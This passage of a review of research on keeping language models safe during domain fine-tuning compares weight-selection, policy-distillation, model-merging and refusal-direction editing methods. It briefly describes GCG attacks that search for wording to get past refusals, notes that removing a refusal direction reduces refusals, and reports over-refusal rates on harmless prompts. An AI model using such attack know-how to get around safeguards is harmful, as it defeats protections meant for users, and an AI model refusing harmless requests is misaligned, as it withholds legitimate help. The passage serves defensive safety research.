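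maximises −g · Δθ, subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the gradient of the target loss, so the first expression is the expected improvement on the target. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the model's answers to the reference prompts. The developer chooses ρ, the amount of disturbance to allow, and ε limits the total size of the change. When both limits apply, the best change points along

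−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number that depends on the two limits.

For example, a model might have two weights that would help equally with medicine, so that g is (−1, −1). If the reference answers are sensitive to the first weight (F = 9) but not the second (F = 0), and α is 1, the best change is proportional to (0.1, 1), so nearly all the learning goes through the second weight. If only the first weight helped with medicine, the learning could not move to the second, and the model would learn less medicine. SAFE-DRIFT then selects the examples whose combined gradients come closest to producing the best change, and ordinary fine-tuning on those examples updates the model.

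Jung and colleagues tested this by selecting a quarter of 2,000 medical exam questions to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo assistant. The reference prompts came from TruthfulQA and from BBQ, a test of social bias. The table compares SAFE-DRIFT with four other ways of choosing examples and shows the changes from the starting model in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

| Selection | MedQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
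|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 |
| Similar wording to the target (DSIR) | +3.9 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Similar gradients to the target (LESS) | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 |
| Varied gradients (Prismatic Synthesis) | +2.7 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

SAFE-DRIFT reduced truthfulness the least, but it also produced the smallest gain in medical knowledge. It lost 2.5 points on TruthfulQA for each point gained on MedQA, compared with 2.1 for random selection. A developer might have done as well on truthfulness by choosing examples at random and training on fewer of them. SAFE-DRIFT did better on social bias, which got worse with random selection but not with SAFE-DRIFT.

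The researchers attribute the poor trade-off to entanglement. For 77% of the medical examples, the useful part of the update overlapped with directions to which the reference answers were sensitive. That figure was only 8% when they trained the model on emotional support conversations. In that case, the model improved at the target task without a trade-off, and also gained 8.4 points on school mathematics and 4.4 on general knowledge.

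Two other settings fell in between. When a base model learned to program, SAFE-DRIFT raised first-attempt accuracy by 13.2 points, compared with 13.6 for random selection, and changed the model's stereotyping score less, though the variation between runs was larger than the difference. When a base model learned to follow instructions, SAFE-DRIFT produced the largest gain on the target and a slight rise in general knowledge. These results suggest that the conflict depends on the task and behaviour, and that the medical case is one of the harder ones.

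In the programming setting, SAFE-DRIFT also did better than mixing reference data into training at 10% or 20%. A KL penalty on the reference prompts reduced the disturbance but usually lowered target accuracy. Both SAFE-DRIFT and the penalty protect only what the reference prompts cover. SAFE-DRIFT also relies on an approximation that holds for small weight changes, so it could miss damage that develops later in training, as in the two-weight example of curvature.

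### Training from a written policy

Hospitals and banks often have written rules about what staff may say long before anyone has collected examples of a model following them. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train a model directly from such a document in three steps:

1. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. The model in training answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The researchers keep the requests where the policy makes the most difference.
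3. The model answers the remaining requests without the policy. Training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the same model that does have the policy in its prompt.

To measure the difference in the second step, the researchers use

s = (average log-probability of the ordinary answer) − (average log-probability of the policy-guided answer)

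Both averages are per token and come from the model without the policy. A high score means the model is much more likely to give its usual answer than the one the policy calls for. On one test, choosing requests this way instead of at random raised the share of disguised harmful requests that a Qwen assistant resisted from 74.1% to 87.6%.

The model learns from its own answers, so this is a form of on-policy training, which caused less forgetting than SFT on outside answers both here and in other experiments. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on medical, legal and financial policies, and had GPT-4o rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. In medicine, the average rating fell from 1.75 to 1.10, while accuracy on MedQA fell slightly, from 58.9% to 57.3%. SFT on safe answers from another model cut accuracy to 46.0%.

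In finance, the harm rating fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on one test and from 1.93 to 1.13 on another. The model still answered 99.3% of harmless requests and kept its score of 42.0% on questions about company accounts. After SFT, it answered only 85.6% of harmless requests and scored 35.3% on the same questions. In law, the harm rating fell from 3.94 to 2.08, and the model answered 98.5% of harmless requests. Both models became safer, but a rating above 2 still allows for a good deal of harm, so neither was reliably safe.

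Over-refusal was more noticeable on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. After training on a general safety policy, the Qwen assistant fully answered 88.8% of them, down from 94.4%. SFT lowered the figure to 81.6%, and putting the policy in the prompt lowered it to 85.2%. For this model, training on the policy improved safety more than including it in every prompt, and the model fully answered more harmless prompts.

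Wu and colleagues started from a general assistant with no domain training, so they showed that a model can keep the domain knowledge it already has while learning how to behave in the field. A developer could apply the method after teaching the model medicine, but would have to check that the model also keeps this new knowledge while learning the behaviour. The teacher can also supply only behaviour that the model can produce when it reads the policy.

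### Adding a chat vector

A chat vector is the difference between an assistant's weights and those of the base model it came from. Developers can add this vector to a domain model built from the same base to try to give it the assistant's behaviour without retraining it.

Suppose the models have only three weights:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
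| Assistant | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Chat vector (assistant minus base) | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Domain model | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Domain model plus chat vector | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

Domain training lowered the third weight by 0.2, but in the combined model that weight is higher than in the base. If it mattered to the domain, the model may have lost some of what it learned. The method works well only if the two sets of changes mostly do not conflict.

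Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, call their version MergeAlign and write it as

θ_merged = θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ)

where θ is the base model, θ_d the domain model and θ_a the assistant. The first two terms add up to θ_d, so this is the domain model plus the chat vector. Jindal and colleagues used the same sum to repair the Llama model they had trained on news.

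The researchers merged medical and financial versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with Meta's assistant. The merged models were about as safe as the assistant and lost very little domain performance. The researchers also tried preference tuning on the domain models, using DPO and ORPO. The table compares the merged medical model with ORPO:

| Method | Medical score | Safe answers to test prompts (%) |
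|---|---|---|
| ORPO with LoRA | 59.8 | 81.5 |
| ORPO with LoRA, different preference data | 60.3 | 86.1 |
| ORPO on all the weights | 58.6 | 89.6 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 |

MergeAlign needs no training and can run on an ordinary processor. However, it copies the result of the extensive preference tuning that Meta's assistant had already gone through, while the ORPO models were trained on one public dataset, so the comparison does not show that adding vectors teaches behaviour better than preference tuning. This hardly matters to a developer who can get both the base model and a good assistant, because the preference tuning is already done. A developer who can get only the assistant cannot compute the vector.

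Merging a Qwen mathematics model with the Qwen assistant made it less safe and worse at mathematics, while the same procedure made a Qwen programming model safer with little loss of coding ability. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Randomly dropping half of each model's changes before merging, to reduce their overlap, did not solve the problem. Jindal and colleagues' merged news model was also weak at school mathematics.

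SafeLoRA, which uses the same vector to edit an adapter, also gives mixed results. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it made Qwen3 4B slightly safer than ordinary LoRA did and better at school mathematics (79.1% against 72.8%). With Qwen3 8B and science questions, it lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 75.9% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.7% to 9.7%. Developers therefore have to test such an edit on the model they are adapting.

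### Restoring refusals without retraining

Another way to repair a finished domain model is to strengthen the internal signal that leads it to refuse. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, which does this with a single edit to the weights.

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers average these lists over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a refusal direction, r. Pushing the model's internal state along r makes it more likely to refuse, and removing r makes it less likely. SPECTRA takes r from the original assistant and edits the domain model so that a layer's output h becomes

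h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of h in the directions most active on harmful prompts. If r · Πh is 20 for a harmful prompt and 1 for a harmless one, the push towards refusal is 20 times as strong for the harmful prompt. The model needs no separate request classifier.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that got a harmful answer from five domain models, before and after the edit. The attempts were either harmful requests from the model's own field or GCG attacks, which use the model's weights to search for wording that gets around its refusals.

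| Starting assistant | Field | Harmful requests from the field | GCG attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 |
| Llama 2 7B | Finance | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 |

Scores on two medical tests did not change for either medical model, and legal and financial scores moved by about three points at most. The models gave fewer harmful answers in their own fields, even though the edit used no medical, legal or financial safety data. This improvement was smallest for the Llama finance model, which gave two fewer harmful answers out of 142 (first column). After the edit, one other type of attack succeeded against the Gemma finance model 10% of the time, up from 8%.

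In an experiment with the Llama medical model, domain training seems to have weakened the mechanism for refusing without destroying it, which helps explain why the repair works. Training had made the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart, and the signal was already weaker when it reached the edited layer. But the original assistant's refusal direction still worked in the domain model. In a simpler version of the edit, it cut successful GCG attacks from 31% to 4%, while the domain model's own direction cut them only to 25%.

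Chhabra and colleagues report that their edit raised unnecessary refusals by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with averages of 7.5 to 94 points for five other editing methods. But they measured this with 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, few of which resemble harmful requests. The increase could be much larger on XSTest.

The effect on longer conversations was also uneven. On a test of whether a model follows earlier instructions, the Gemma finance model fell from 29.4% to 13.0%, while the Gemma medical model rose from 10.1% to 23.5%. All the models did poorly on this test to begin with, so the changes may be mostly noise. They are still a reason to test models in conversation as well as on exams.

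### Defences that make the loss worse

Some methods designed to protect safety during fine-tuning do the opposite when the training data is harmless. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared several of them on medicine and finance. The starting model gave in to 4.5% of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage after training:

| Method | Medicine | Finance |
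|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, no defence | 14.0 | 81.0 |
| Vaccine | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| SAP | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| EWC | 9.5 | 78.5 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 88.5 |
| Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning | 4.0 | 2.0 |

During training, Vaccine slightly changes the model's internal values in the direction that most increases the task loss, so that the model learns to withstand disturbance. According to the paper, this direction leads towards harmful behaviour when the data contains no harmful examples. SAP guides its adjustments with a detector trained on harmful examples. The detector never activates on harmless data, so the adjustments become arbitrary.

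*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), which introduced SAP, reports that the method improves safety on harmless data. The new results contradict this for medicine but not for finance, where SAP did somewhat better than ordinary SFT. Both papers propose a method, and such papers tend to find that their own method beats its rivals, partly because researchers know best how to tune it. Still, poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain a jump from 14% to 99%, and developers should not assume that adding a defence is harmless.

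Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning searches at each stage for the small disturbance that would move the model's answers furthest from those of a frozen copy of the original assistant, then trains the model to resist it. A second penalty limits changes in the most vulnerable layers. The programming model trained this way solved 78.0% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 72.0% after ordinary SFT, and complied with 2.5% of harmful requests. If other groups can reproduce this, it is strong evidence that learning to program need not conflict with refusing harmful requests.

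The paper also found that most of the damage occurred within the first 50 to 250 training steps, so early stopping has little time to help. The model's internal states hardly changed overall, with a similarity above 0.988, where 1 means identical. As in the SPECTRA experiments, the model seems to have kept most of what it needed to refuse but stopped acting on it.

### Whether the methods restore more than refusals

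SPECTRA is designed to leave a model's answer almost unchanged when the request isn't harmful, even if the answer is bad. Most users of a medical assistant make requests of this kind, such as a man who describes chest pain and blames his dinner.

Methods that keep a model close to its starting point can protect more kinds of behaviour, provided the original model behaved well. SAFE-DRIFT accepts any reference prompts, so a developer could include prompts from patients who suggest their own diagnosis. But it preserves the original answers whether or not they were right. If the original assistant tended to agree with such patients, the adapted one will too. The approach also protected honesty only partly, since truthfulness still fell in the medical experiment.

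A chat vector carries over everything that assistant training changed, which should include asking questions and admitting uncertainty as well as refusing. Thakkar and colleagues measured safety with harmful prompts and plan to test the merged models on safety questions from the models' own fields. Merging restored the ability of Jindal and colleagues' news model to follow ordinary instructions, which is some evidence of wider benefits.

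PolicyAlign comes closest to training for care. In one of its medical tests, the model must decide whether to answer a request, answer with caution or refuse, and the trained model did better than models trained with the other methods. A hospital's policy could also say that urgent advice comes first and that the assistant must ask about other symptoms. However, the method as tested generates only requests that violate the policy, so the model would get no practice with cases like the man and his antacid. Adding ordinary patients' questions to the first step would be a small change, and the filter would then select those where the hospital's rules change the answer most.
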